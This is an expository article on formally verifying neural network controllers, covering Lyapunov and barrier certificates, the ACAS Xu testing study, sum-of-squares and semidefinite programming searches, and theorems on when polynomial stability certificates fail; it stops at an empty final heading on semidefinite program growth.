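# Formal verification of neural network controllers and the limits of sum-of-squares and semidefinite certificates

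## What it means to certify a neural network controller

Formally verifying a neural network controller means proving mathematically that the machine it controls behaves acceptably from every starting state in some range, including states nobody has tested. The proof usually uses a certificate, which is a function or set with a few properties that a computer can check. The best-known certificates are Lyapunov functions, which go back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. Control engineers relied on them long before anyone used a neural network to control a robot.

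Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that learned controllers are spreading in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems, where good test results are not enough. Lujie Yang, a researcher quoted in MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024), likewise says that humanoid robots and robotic dogs perform impressively but lack formal guarantees. Engineers long computed certificates for nonlinear systems with sum-of-squares programming, which uses convex optimisation to search among polynomials. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) says that researchers more recently turned to neural certificates because sum-of-squares programming is restricted to polynomials and scales poorly.

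### The closed loop

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the control input u, fixes how the system moves next. For a pendulum balancing upright, the state is the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω, and the input is a torque at the pivot. The dynamics are the rule ẋ = f(x, u), where the dot means rate of change. For the pendulum, with mass m, length L, friction b and gravity g, the rule is

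θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = (g/L) sin θ − (b/mL²) ω + u/(mL²).

A controller π is a function from states to inputs. Setting u = π(x) gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), which combines the physical system and its controller into one dynamical system with no free input. Digital controllers act at discrete time steps, so many papers work in discrete time, with xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), or F(xₜ) for short. An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop remains if it starts there, here θ = ω = 0.

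The controller can be a very small network. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, z) of a weighted sum z of its inputs. Take m, L and g all equal to 1, no friction, and two neurons:

π(θ, ω) = ½ − ReLU(2θ + ω + ½) + ReLU(2θ + ω − ½).

While 2θ + ω lies between −½ and ½, the controller applies a torque of −(2θ + ω), which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. Outside this range, the torque stays at its limit of ½ in one direction or the other. Each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane of angles and velocities, and between the lines the controller is linear. Larger networks have the same structure with many more pieces.

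Gravity accelerates this pendulum at a rate of sin θ, which exceeds ½ once θ passes 30 degrees, so if it is released at rest from 45 degrees, it falls over whatever the network does. The controller therefore works only from some starting states. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop settles at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if this region includes a neighbourhood of it and trajectories that start close to it stay close.

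### Lyapunov's conditions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, rather like an energy. In both kinds of time V must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The remaining condition is that V falls along every trajectory:

- continuous time: ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x other than the equilibrium;
- discrete time: V(F(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x other than the equilibrium.

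A Lyapunov condition can be checked without solving the equations of motion, because it concerns a single instant or a single step rather than the whole future. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove the discrete version by contradiction. Since V never rises and never drops below zero, it tends to some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would remain forever in a ring that excludes the equilibrium, and by continuity V would drop by at least some fixed amount at each step. After enough steps V would be below c, which contradicts c being its limit.

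For the two-neuron pendulum, V = (3/2)θ² + θω + ω² works near the top. On the square where |θ| and |ω| are at most 1/6, neither torque limit comes into play, and the rate of change of V is

−θ² − ω² − (θ + 2ω)(θ − sin θ).

The last term is never larger than θ²/72 on that square, so V falls everywhere on it except at the equilibrium.

Even though V falls throughout the square, the whole square may not lie in the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave it. From the corner θ = ω = 1/6, for example, the pendulum swings outwards and immediately enters unchecked states. The certificate therefore covers only a sublevel set, the states with V ≤ ρ, where ρ is small enough that the set fits inside the square. Here ρ = 0.023 works. A trajectory can't leave this set, because V would have to rise above ρ, and V only falls there. V therefore keeps falling, and the pendulum settles upright.

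The sublevel set is therefore an inner estimate of the region of attraction, and it may be much smaller than that region. For a pendulum starting at rest, it includes angles up to about 7 degrees, but a longer energy argument shows that the network recovers from any angle below 30 degrees. Published certificates also underestimate the region. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), simulated trajectories converged from outside the verified region and even from outside the box on which the check ran.

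In discrete time, a trajectory can jump over the rim and out of the box in a single step. Li and colleagues account for this by fixing κ > 0 and requiring that every x in the box satisfy either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both F(x) in the box and V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). Every state in the box with V below ρ then has a successor that is also in the box with V below ρ.

Near the equilibrium, V and its rate of change both shrink to zero, which makes a strict inequality hard to confirm numerically. Many continuous-time checks leave out a small ball around that point. Such a check proves only that the system reaches the ball, as *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) points out about two earlier methods, which skipped a ball of radius 0.2 for the pendulum.

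### Barrier functions and reachable sets

Sometimes a controller only has to keep the system out of unsafe states, whether or not the system settles. A drone, for example, must not hit a wall. A barrier function h can certify this. It is at most zero on every permitted starting state and positive on every unsafe state, and along trajectories it satisfies dh/dt ≤ −αh(x) for some α > 0. Where h = 0, this condition means h cannot increase, so no trajectory crosses from the safe side. (Some authors, including Li and colleagues, flip the sign of h.) Dawson and colleagues note that every Lyapunov function yields barrier functions through its sublevel sets. For the pendulum, h = V − 0.023 proves that no trajectory starting in the certified set ever tips past 8 degrees.

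A reachable set contains every state the closed loop can be in after t seconds or t steps, given a set of starting states. Computing it exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics and neural controllers, so tools compute an enclosure, a larger set guaranteed to contain the true one, and use it as the starting set for the next step. If none of these enclosures contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the unsafe states in that enclosure.

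### Why sampled tests do not suffice

Lyapunov's conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so testing finitely many does not by itself prove that they hold. Training has the same problem, because a network learns to satisfy the conditions at sampled points. Dawson and colleagues stress that zero training loss is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid.

Checking sampled states can amount to a proof if there is a bound on what happens between them. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) lays a grid over the states so that no state is further than τ from a grid point. It then requires V to fall at each grid point by more than Lτ, where L limits how fast the change in V can vary from one state to the next. This guarantees that V also falls between grid points, but it can take a very large number of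 checks. With a hundred points per axis, the pendulum needs ten thousand checks and a system with six state variables needs a trillion. Overestimating L makes the required grid even finer.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows how much plain testing can miss. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its designers had proposed compressing a huge table of turn advisories into 45 neural networks. Earlier work had assessed the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran instead worked backwards from near-collision states, using a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid, and replayed each starting state this analysis flagged on the original networks. They usually found a real near-collision within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder when the system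 turned it back into the intruder's path.

They then ran random simulations under the same assumptions, in a hundred batches of 1.5 million runs. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 unsafe runs on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. Across all 150 million runs with vertical closing, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in an unsafe case, while the backward analysis found an unsafe case at 964.

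The study also shows why checking the network alone is not enough. Much earlier work on these networks verified properties such as "if the intruder is dead ahead, command a turn". A network can satisfy that property and still command the turn too late, because whether a turn comes in time also depends on the aircraft's motion.

### Finding a certificate and checking it

Certifying a neural network controller means finding a candidate certificate and then checking it. The check must prove that the candidate meets its conditions at every state in the region. The search can use any method, including guesswork, because the guarantee depends only on the check.

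Sum-of-squares programming finds a certificate and checks it in one optimisation. Most work with neural certificates separates the two steps in a loop that trains a candidate, searches for states that violate the conditions, and adds those states to the training data before training again. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, illustrate a round of this with an eight-neuron candidate on a two-variable system. The candidate's ReLUs cut the domain into 16 regions, the checker found violations in ten of them, and those counterexamples went back into training. The search can take much less computation than the check. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses quick gradient-based attacks to find violating states during training and calls a rigorous verifier only at the end.

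A failed search for a certificate may mean that the system is unstable, that the chosen family of functions contains no certificate for it, or that the training went badly. A failed check of a candidate certificate is more informative if it produces a state that violates the required conditions, but this rules out only that candidate, and the system may still be stable.

A checker is sound if it never approves a false claim, and complete if it eventually settles every claim, true or false. Soundness is the property that matters for safety, because an unsound checker can pass a controller that crashes, whereas an incomplete one can only fail to approve a good controller or use computing time without reaching an answer. Interval-style bounds on a network's output are typically sound but incomplete, since they are always correct but may be too loose to settle a claim. Splitting the region into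 smaller pieces tightens the bounds, and in principle this makes many tools complete. In practice they run under a time limit, and the verifier that Li and colleagues describe can return "unknown" as well as "verified" or "falsified".

Some of this computation looks unavoidable, because Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A single state that violates the Lyapunov conditions refutes a candidate quickly, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can confirm every valid candidate in polynomial time.

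A soundness theorem covers only the system for which it is proved. Bak and Tran prove theirs for the system with rounded states, and they state that safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original. Their counterexamples also hold for the original system because Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks.

### The model and the plant

Every certificate applies to a model, f, of the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. The pendulum proof above assumes a frictionless pivot, exact readings of angle and velocity, and a motor that delivers its torque instantly. Dawson and colleagues list errors in the estimated state, delay, outside disturbances, unmodelled dynamics and actuator limits among the problems that can break a guarantee on hardware.

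*Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) plots a case in which an earlier method, which ignored uncertainty in the dynamics, certified a region larger than the true region of attraction. The controller does not bring some starting states in such a region to the equilibrium, even though they are certified.

Engineers can widen the model to allow for uncertainty about the plant. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, considers the system ẋ = −x + αx³ with V = ½x². If α is exactly 1, the certified region is |x| < 1. If α may lie anywhere between ¾ and 3/2, the same V works for every value, but the region shrinks to |x| < √(2/3), about 0.82. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the model error as an unknown function to learn from measurements, which gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. Both approaches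 still assume a bound on the model error, and only measurement can support that assumption.

Idealized assumptions weaken a proof of safety more than they weaken a counterexample. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. A proof of safety under these assumptions would have been a modest result, but the near-collision they found is hard to dismiss because the system should at least work under ideal conditions.

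### What counts as evidence

Claims about which certification methods work rest on different kinds of evidence. Theorems are the strongest kind where they apply. For example, the co-NP-completeness result applies to every future checker of ReLU Lyapunov functions, on any hardware. But theorems about how much computation a method needs mostly describe worst cases, and a method that is impractical in the worst case may work well on the systems people care about. Theorems about correctness usually assume exact arithmetic, which most solvers don't use.

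An audit of solver output uses stricter methods to recheck the certificates a solver has produced. One false certificate is enough to show that the solver's answers need a second check, but a clean result applies only to the problems audited.

Most of the numbers in the literature come from researchers testing their own methods. These tests are good evidence that a method can work, for instance that it can certify a controller of a certain size on a certain plant in a certain number of minutes. They are weaker evidence about how it compares with rival methods, because the researchers chose the systems and know their own tool best. Direct comparisons on the same systems with the same time limit help, but it still matters who ran them. Yarbrough and colleagues, for example, report from their own comparison that their program enumerates the regions of ReLU networks more than 150 times faster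 than competing tools.

Competitions deal with part of this, since each team sets up its own tool and all teams face the same benchmarks. But participants and organisers propose those benchmarks, which may differ greatly from the system an engineer needs to certify.

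## How sum-of-squares programming searches for a stability proof

Lyapunov's conditions require that, at every state except the equilibrium, a function V is positive and its rate of change along trajectories, V̇, is negative. If V and the closed-loop dynamics are polynomials, then −V̇ is a polynomial too, and the task is to prove that V and −V̇ are never negative. Checking whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general once its degree reaches four.

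In his doctoral thesis, *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization*, Parrilo (2000) replaced the hard question of whether a polynomial is ever negative with a stricter but easier one, whether it is a sum of squares (SOS). A polynomial p is SOS if p = h₁² + … + hₘ² for some polynomials hᵢ, so it can't be negative. Some polynomials that are never negative aren't SOS, so the method can fail to prove a true claim. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, credit the technique to both Parrilo and Jean Lasserre, whose 2001 paper concerned the global minimum of a polynomial.

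### From a polynomial to a matrix

Parrilo's first example is the polynomial

p(x, y) = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

It isn't obvious that p is never negative, because the third term is never positive and the second can have either sign. To look for squares, list the monomials of half the degree, z = (x², y², xy), and write p = zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric 3×3 matrix known as a Gram matrix. Multiplying out gives

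zᵀQz = q₁₁x⁴ + 2q₁₃x³y + (2q₁₂ + q₃₃)x²y² + 2q₂₃xy³ + q₂₂y⁴.

The coefficients must match those of p, so q₁₁ = 2, q₁₃ = 1, q₂₃ = 0, q₂₂ = 5 and 2q₁₂ + q₃₃ = −1. These are five equations for six unknowns, because x²y² arises in two ways, as x² times y² and as xy times itself. One number therefore remains free. With q₁₂ = −λ, the rows of Q are

(2, −λ, 1), (−λ, 5, 0), (1, 0, 2λ − 1).

Every λ gives the same polynomial p, but the eigenvalues of Q change with λ. If Q has no negative eigenvalue, it factors as LᵀL, so p = (Lz)ᵀ(Lz), the sum of the squares of the entries of Lz. Conversely, any way of writing p as a sum of squares yields such a Q. So p is SOS exactly when some λ gives a Q with no negative eigenvalue.

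| λ | Rows of Q | Eigenvalues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0, 1), (0, 5, 0), (1, 0, −1) | −1.30, 2.30, 5 | fails |
| 3 | (2, −3, 1), (−3, 5, 0), (1, 0, 5) | 0, 5, 7 | valid but singular |
| 2 | (2, −2, 1), (−2, 5, 0), (1, 0, 3) | 0.65, 3.28, 6.07 | valid, all positive |

The matrix for λ = 0 fails because the vector v = (0, 0, 1) gives vᵀQv = −1. This is no evidence against p, since z can never equal (0, 0, 1): if x² is zero, so is xy. With λ = 3 the factorisation gives

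p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)²,

which proves that p is never negative. With λ = 2 it gives a different proof of the same fact:

p = 2(x² − y² + ½xy)² + 3(y² + ⅓xy)² + (13/6)(xy)².

The determinant of Q is −2λ³ + λ² + 20λ − 15, and Q has no negative eigenvalue when λ lies between about 0.77 and 3. Because λ = 3 is the upper end of this range, any increase from there makes an eigenvalue negative. The small errors that solvers make in the entries of Q would not do so at λ = 2.

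### What the solver does

Finding a symmetric matrix that satisfies linear equations and has no negative eigenvalue is a semidefinite program (SDP). An SDP may also have a linear objective to minimise. *SOSOPT* (Seiler, 2013), the manual for a toolbox that converts SOS problems into SDPs, describes two ways to do the conversion. The toolbox can keep all the entries of Q as unknowns and impose the matching equations, or solve those equations first and search only over the numbers that remain free. For the quartic, the first method has six unknowns and the second has only λ.

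Most SDP solvers use an interior-point method. As Martin-Dorel and Roux describe it, the solver starts from a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, such as the identity. This matrix usually violates the linear equations, so the solver changes it step by step to reduce the violation. A barrier term, usually −log det Q, keeps the eigenvalues from going negative because it grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero. If there is an objective, the solver gradually reduces the weight of the barrier so that it can approach an optimum at the edge of the allowed set. The quartic problem has no objective, so only the barrier distinguishes between valid matrices. The determinant is largest at λ = 2, so in exact arithmetic the method would settle there.

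The solver stops when the remaining violation is small enough, typically around 10⁻⁸, and its objective value is close enough to a bound on the best possible value. *SOSTOOLS*, the user's guide to a widely used toolbox (Papachristodoulou, Prajna and colleagues, 2013), includes the log of a small problem with five equations. The gap between the value and the bound fell from 7 to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in ten iterations, which took 0.4 seconds. The solver can also report that no solution exists or that it ran into numerical trouble.

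Roux (2025) notes in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* that semidefinite programming has no equivalent of the simplex method, which can solve linear programs exactly. The computed Gram matrix therefore represents a polynomial slightly different from p, so a rigorous proof needs a further check.

### Searching for a Lyapunov function

For a stability proof, V can also be a sum of chosen monomials with unknown coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. Each coefficient of −V̇ is then a linear function of the cᵢ, because V̇ = ∇V · f and f is known. Matching coefficients therefore gives linear equations in the cᵢ and the entries of two Gram matrices, and one SDP can solve for all of them together. SOS guarantees only that a polynomial is never negative, so users subtract a small positive term such as ε(x² + y²) from V and from −V̇ and require the results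 to be SOS. This makes V and −V̇ strictly positive away from the equilibrium.

Parrilo tried this on the system

ẋ = −x − 2y²,  ẏ = −y − xy − 2y³.

He began with a general V of degree four, which has twelve unknown coefficients once the constant and linear terms are gone. The Gram matrix for V was 5×5 and the one for −V̇ was 8×8. Many functions V satisfied the conditions, so he added an objective that penalised the terms above degree two, and the solution was V = x² + 2y². This gives

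−V̇ = 4y² + 2(x + 2y²)²,

which is positive everywhere except at the origin. V also grows without limit in every direction, so the system settles at the origin from any starting state.

A person guessing at V would probably have missed it. For V = ax² + cy², the rate of decrease is

−V̇ = 2ax² + (4a + 2c)xy² + 4cy⁴ + 2cy².

When y is large, the last term is negligible, and the sum of the other three stays nonnegative only if (2a + c)² ≤ 8ac, which rearranges to (2a − c)² ≤ 0. So c must equal 2a, and the natural guess x² + y² fails. Tedrake ran the search over all quadratic V and recovered the same coefficients to within the solver's tolerance.

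The SOSTOOLS guide has an example with three state variables in which the third equation contains the fraction 3x₃/(x₃² + 1). This isn't a polynomial, but x₃² + 1 is always positive, so multiplying −V̇ by it clears the fraction without changing any sign. The standard test, which looks only at the linear part of the dynamics near the equilibrium, can't settle stability here because one of its eigenvalues is zero. The toolbox found

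V = 5.5489x₁² + 4.1068x₂² + 1.7945x₃².

A reader can confirm this one by hand. The only term in the dynamics that increases V contributes 6 × 1.7945 x₁²x₃² to V̇, and another term contributes −2 × 5.5489 x₁²x₃², which slightly more than cancels it.

The method finds and proves the certificate in a single optimisation. Its main attraction is that this optimisation is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. In exact arithmetic, a failed search therefore means that no V of the chosen degree satisfies the SOS conditions. When the search succeeds, the Gram matrices are the proof, and anyone can recheck them without repeating the search. Cunis (2025), in *Nonlinear Sum-of-squares Optimization*, suggests that a manufacturer could generate the certificate, which is hard, and a regulator could verify it, which is easier.

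The alternatives to SOS in 2000 included exact decision procedures for polynomial inequalities, but Parrilo notes that their running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Other methods enclosed the nonlinear system in a family of uncertain linear ones, while SOS treats polynomial nonlinearities exactly. SOS was also quick on small problems. Papachristodoulou and colleagues report that all but one of the guide's examples took less than ten seconds on a 700 MHz PC.

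Tedrake finds the method surprisingly effective, even though some nonnegative polynomials are not SOS. He suggests this is because Lyapunov's conditions are inequalities, so if one V works, many nearby functions usually work too. Parrilo's system is an exception if V must be quadratic, since only one ratio of V's coefficients works.

### Restricting the claim to a region

Most controlled machines, like the pendulum with the two-neuron controller, are stable only from some starting states. For these systems, V has to decrease only inside a sublevel set, so the proof needs a way to exclude the states outside it. The pendulum's controller also isn't polynomial, and a ReLU network needs an encoding before SOS methods apply.

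Multipliers provide this. To prove that p ≥ 0 wherever q ≥ 0, it is enough to find an SOS polynomial σ, the multiplier, such that p − σq is also SOS. Wherever q ≥ 0, p is at least σq, which is at least zero. Wherever q is negative, −σq is positive or zero, so p − σq can be SOS even if p itself is negative there. For a region of attraction, p is −V̇ and q is ρ − V, and the condition becomes

−V̇ − σ(ρ − V) is SOS, with σ SOS.

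Tedrake's system ẋ = −x + x³, whose region of attraction is |x| < 1, is small enough to work through. With V = x², −V̇ = 2x² − 2x⁴. A multiplier of degree two has to be σ = cx² with c ≥ 0, because any constant term would make the expression negative at x = 0. The condition is then that

(2 − cρ)x² + (c − 2)x⁴

is SOS, which holds exactly when c ≥ 2 and cρ ≤ 2. The largest possible ρ is therefore 1, with c = 2, and this recovers the whole region of attraction.

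The problem in this example is not convex, because the unknowns c and ρ are multiplied together. This makes it bilinear, meaning linear in each unknown when the other is fixed. A convex set contains the midpoint of any two of its points. Here c = 2, ρ = 1 and c = 4, ρ = ½ are both allowed, but their midpoint, c = 3, ρ = ¾, is not, because cρ is 2.25.

When V is fixed, this is only a minor difficulty because ρ is a single number. The user fixes ρ, solves a convex problem for σ, and raises or lowers ρ by bisection until the largest value that works is known to the desired accuracy. *A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction* (2026) still uses SOS this way to validate a V that another method has produced.

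Parrilo avoided the bisection with a different condition. For a two-variable system and V = x² + y², he required

(V − γ)(x² + y²) + rV̇ to be SOS,

where r is a polynomial with free coefficients that need not be SOS. At any state where V̇ = 0, this forces either V ≥ γ or x = y = 0. If V falls near the origin, it must then fall throughout the set V < γ, because V̇ can't change sign there without passing through zero. The unknowns γ and r are never multiplied together, so one convex problem gives the best γ. The certified disc had a radius of 2.667, compared with 1.911 in an earlier publication. No larger disc was possible with this V, because V̇ is zero at a point on the disc's edge.

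A fixed V often comes from the controller's design. A linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for the linear part of the dynamics, comes with a quadratic cost function that Tedrake recommends as a first candidate for V. *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues, 2009) used SOS to compute regions of stability around many such controllers and combined the controllers into one policy for a robot.

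### Alternating between V and the multiplier

A better V can certify a much larger region. But if V is also unknown, the condition contains the product of σ and V, both of which have many unknown coefficients, so bisection on one number no longer helps. The common remedy is to fix one polynomial, solve for the other, and then swap. *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) sets out one round of this:

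1. Fix V, and find a multiplier and the largest level γ for which V falls throughout the set V ≤ γ.
2. Choose simple shapes, such as ellipsoids, and use further multipliers to find how far each can grow while still fitting inside that set.
3. Fix all the multipliers, γ and the shapes, and solve for a new V that satisfies the same conditions.
4. Divide V by γ, so that the next level is close to 1, and start again.

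The old V remains a valid answer in the third step, so in exact arithmetic the guaranteed shapes never shrink between rounds. However, they may stop growing well short of the best possible region. Olucak and Cunis (2026) add in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* that alternation is generally not guaranteed to converge and needs a valid V to start from.

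Their own method updates V and σ together. It replaces the bilinear condition with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the resulting convex SOS problem for a direction, and determines how far to move in that direction. They prove that it converges if it starts close enough to a solution. On a model of the F/A-18 fighter under its flight control laws, with seven state variables, it finished in 19 iterations and 53 seconds. Alternation hadn't converged after 100 iterations and 277 seconds, and its V was still a very poor fit to the safe region that both methods were meant to fill.

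They also tested both methods on robot arms with up to twelve links, which have 24 state variables. From a sensible starting V, both reached almost the same answer at every size, but alternation was slower. With 24 variables, it took about ten hours, compared with 97 minutes for the new method. From a deliberately invalid start, alternation couldn't begin, while the new method found a valid solution at every size.

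Olucak and Cunis tested their own method on systems they chose, so the ratios may differ on other systems. The arms don't have polynomial dynamics, so the certified regions hold only for a quadratic approximation of each closed loop.

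## Theorems on what polynomial certificates can prove and how large they grow

When an SOS search fails, even in exact arithmetic, a valid V of the chosen degree may still exist, with −V̇ nonnegative but not a sum of squares. The system may instead need a V of higher degree, or have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. Each case occurs for some systems, and a better solver would not help in any of them.

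### Nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares

David Hilbert proved in 1888 that nonnegative polynomials are always sums of squares in only three cases: one variable, degree two, and degree four in two variables. Explicit exceptions took much longer to find. Theodore Motzkin published the first in the 1960s:

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². Suppose M were a sum of squares of polynomials. None of these polynomials could contain an x³ term, because squaring it would add a positive multiple of x⁶ that nothing could cancel. The same reasoning then rules out y³, x², y², x and y in turn, which leaves only 1, xy, x²y and xy². The only product of these that gives x²y² is xy times itself, so the coefficient of x²y² in M would be a sum of squared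 numbers and could not be negative. That coefficient is −3, so M is not a sum of squares.

Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, used M to build a stable two-variable system for which the SOS search finds no quadratic Lyapunov function. For V = ½(x² + y²), the rate of decrease −V̇ equals M(x − 1, y − 1). This V proves global stability, with a short extra argument for three states where V̇ is zero but the system keeps moving. Every other valid quadratic is a multiple of V, so the search fails at degree two, but it succeeds at degree four.

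Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that, for some classes of system, if a polynomial Lyapunov function V exists, then a sum-of-squares certificate exists at a high enough degree. Their result covers homogeneous systems, in which every term of the dynamics has the same degree, and two-variable systems under a mild extra condition. The proof replaces V with a high enough power of V. They left the general case open.

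### Stable systems with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo published a very simple example in 2011:

ẋ = −x + xy,  ẏ = −y.

Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), gives the full proof. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² is positive away from the origin and grows without limit in every direction, and

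V̇ = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²) / (1 + x²).

This is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the system settles there from any starting state.

No polynomial can prove this, because trajectories travel very far out before returning. The equations have an exact solution, y(t) = y₀e⁻ᵗ and x(t) = x₀ exp(y₀(1 − e⁻ᵗ) − t). From the starting state (k, αk), with k > 1 and α > 0, the trajectory reaches (exp(α(k − 1)), α) at time ln k. With k = 10 and α = 1, it goes from (10, 10) to about (8,103, 1). A Lyapunov function would have to be smaller at the later state. But as k grows, a polynomial V grows exponentially at the later state and only polynomially at the starting state, unless V doesn't depend on x along the line y = α, which can happen for only finitely many α. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that ratios of polynomials fail for this system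 too.

The trouble in this example arises far from the origin. Near it, even V = x² + y² works, and it falls throughout a disc of radius 2.6. Other systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the equilibrium, however small. Andrea Bacciotti and Lionel Rosier found the first, but it needs an irrational coefficient. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, gave one of degree seven without that drawback. Its trajectories circle the origin almost along the curves on which

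W = (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²)

is constant, and they drift inwards slowly. Close to the origin the drift is negligible compared with the rotation. The lowest-degree part of any polynomial V would therefore have to be constant on those curves, which makes it a multiple of a power of W. No positive power of W is a polynomial, because x² + y² is not a factor of x⁴ + y⁴. The ratio W is itself a valid Lyapunov function.

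Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that homogeneous systems, at least, always have polynomial Lyapunov functions if they are stable. Together with their own theorem, this would have meant that SOS programming could always prove stability for that class. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture with a two-variable cubic system that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found. They also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, the system is

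ṙ = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1),  θ̇ = r².

Over a full turn the distance shrinks by a factor of about 535, but twice in each turn it grows by a factor of 34 on the way. A Lyapunov function has to fall even while the distance grows, so its value on a circle must vary strongly with the angle. Let p(θ) be the value on the unit circle of a homogeneous polynomial V of degree 2N. If V never rises, then at every angle

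p′/(2Np) ≤ 1 − 5 cos 2θ.

Liu and Fitzsimmons compare the Fourier coefficients of the two sides at the frequency of cos 2θ. The coefficient on the right has size 5/2. The left side can account for less than 1 of this, whatever the degree, and the gap between the two sides for at most 1. The total is less than 2, so no such V exists. With a further argument, they rule out every other polynomial, even close to the origin.

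### Polynomial certificates on bounded regions

In the examples that fail near the equilibrium, the linear part of the dynamics is zero, and trajectories approach the origin more slowly than exponentially. Many controllers instead make the system exponentially stable on a region, meaning that every trajectory that starts there satisfies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ K‖x(0)‖e^(−λt) for some fixed K and λ > 0. Matthew Peet proved in *Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions* (2007) that such systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions.

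*A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (Peet and Papachristodoulou, 2012) shows that V can also be SOS and bounds its degree. The proof starts from a standard Lyapunov function, the integral of ‖φ(s, x)‖² over a fixed time, where φ(s, x) is the state the system reaches from x after time s. Because φ is rarely a polynomial, the proof approximates it with Picard iteration, which repeatedly integrates the dynamics along the previous approximation. If the dynamics are polynomial, so is every approximation. With dynamics of degree q, N time intervals and k iterations on each, the degree of V is less than 2q^(Nk−1).

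The values of N and k depend on K, λ and how quickly the dynamics vary from state to state. For cubic dynamics, the formula gives a bound of 6 when Nk is 2, 54 when Nk is 4, and 486 when Nk is 6. Peet and Papachristodoulou applied it to the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard two-variable test system, and estimated a bound of 6. Their V decreased throughout a ball of radius 0.25, where x² + y² did not, but it failed on a ball of radius 1.

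Papers often cite the 2011 example as a limit on polynomial certificates, but on a bounded box it is no obstacle. If |y| is at most Y at the start, the system is exponentially stable with λ = 1 and K = e^Y, so Peet's theorem applies. An explicit certificate is also easy to build. The quantity xe^y decays exactly exponentially in this system, so x²e^(2y) + y² is a Lyapunov function. Let T(y) be the Taylor polynomial of e^(2y) up to degree six, and take

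V = x²T(y) + 1000y².

Then V̇ = −x²(2T(y) − (2y)⁷/720) − 2000y², which is negative for every y ≤ 3 except at the origin. The set V < 9000 lies inside |y| < 3 and contains every state with |x| ≤ 10 and |y| ≤ 2. A polynomial of degree eight therefore proves that trajectories from all these states converge to the origin.

These theorems don't guarantee that an SOS search will succeed. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that making V SOS is trivial, because V² is a valid Lyapunov function whenever V is. The search also needs an SOS proof that V decreases, which means proving that −V̇ is positive. Under a mild technical condition, a theorem by Mihai Putinar guarantees an SOS proof of positivity, with multipliers of high enough degree, for any polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded region. But −V̇ is zero at the equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't cover it there. The theorem applies if the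 check excludes a small ball around the equilibrium.

A user also can't tell from the size of the system when to stop raising the degree. Ahmadi and Parrilo constructed stable cubic systems in two variables for which the minimum degree of V can be arbitrarily high. The Peet–Papachristodoulou bound can limit the degree only because it uses K and λ, which the user must know or estimate.

### How fast the semidefinite program grows

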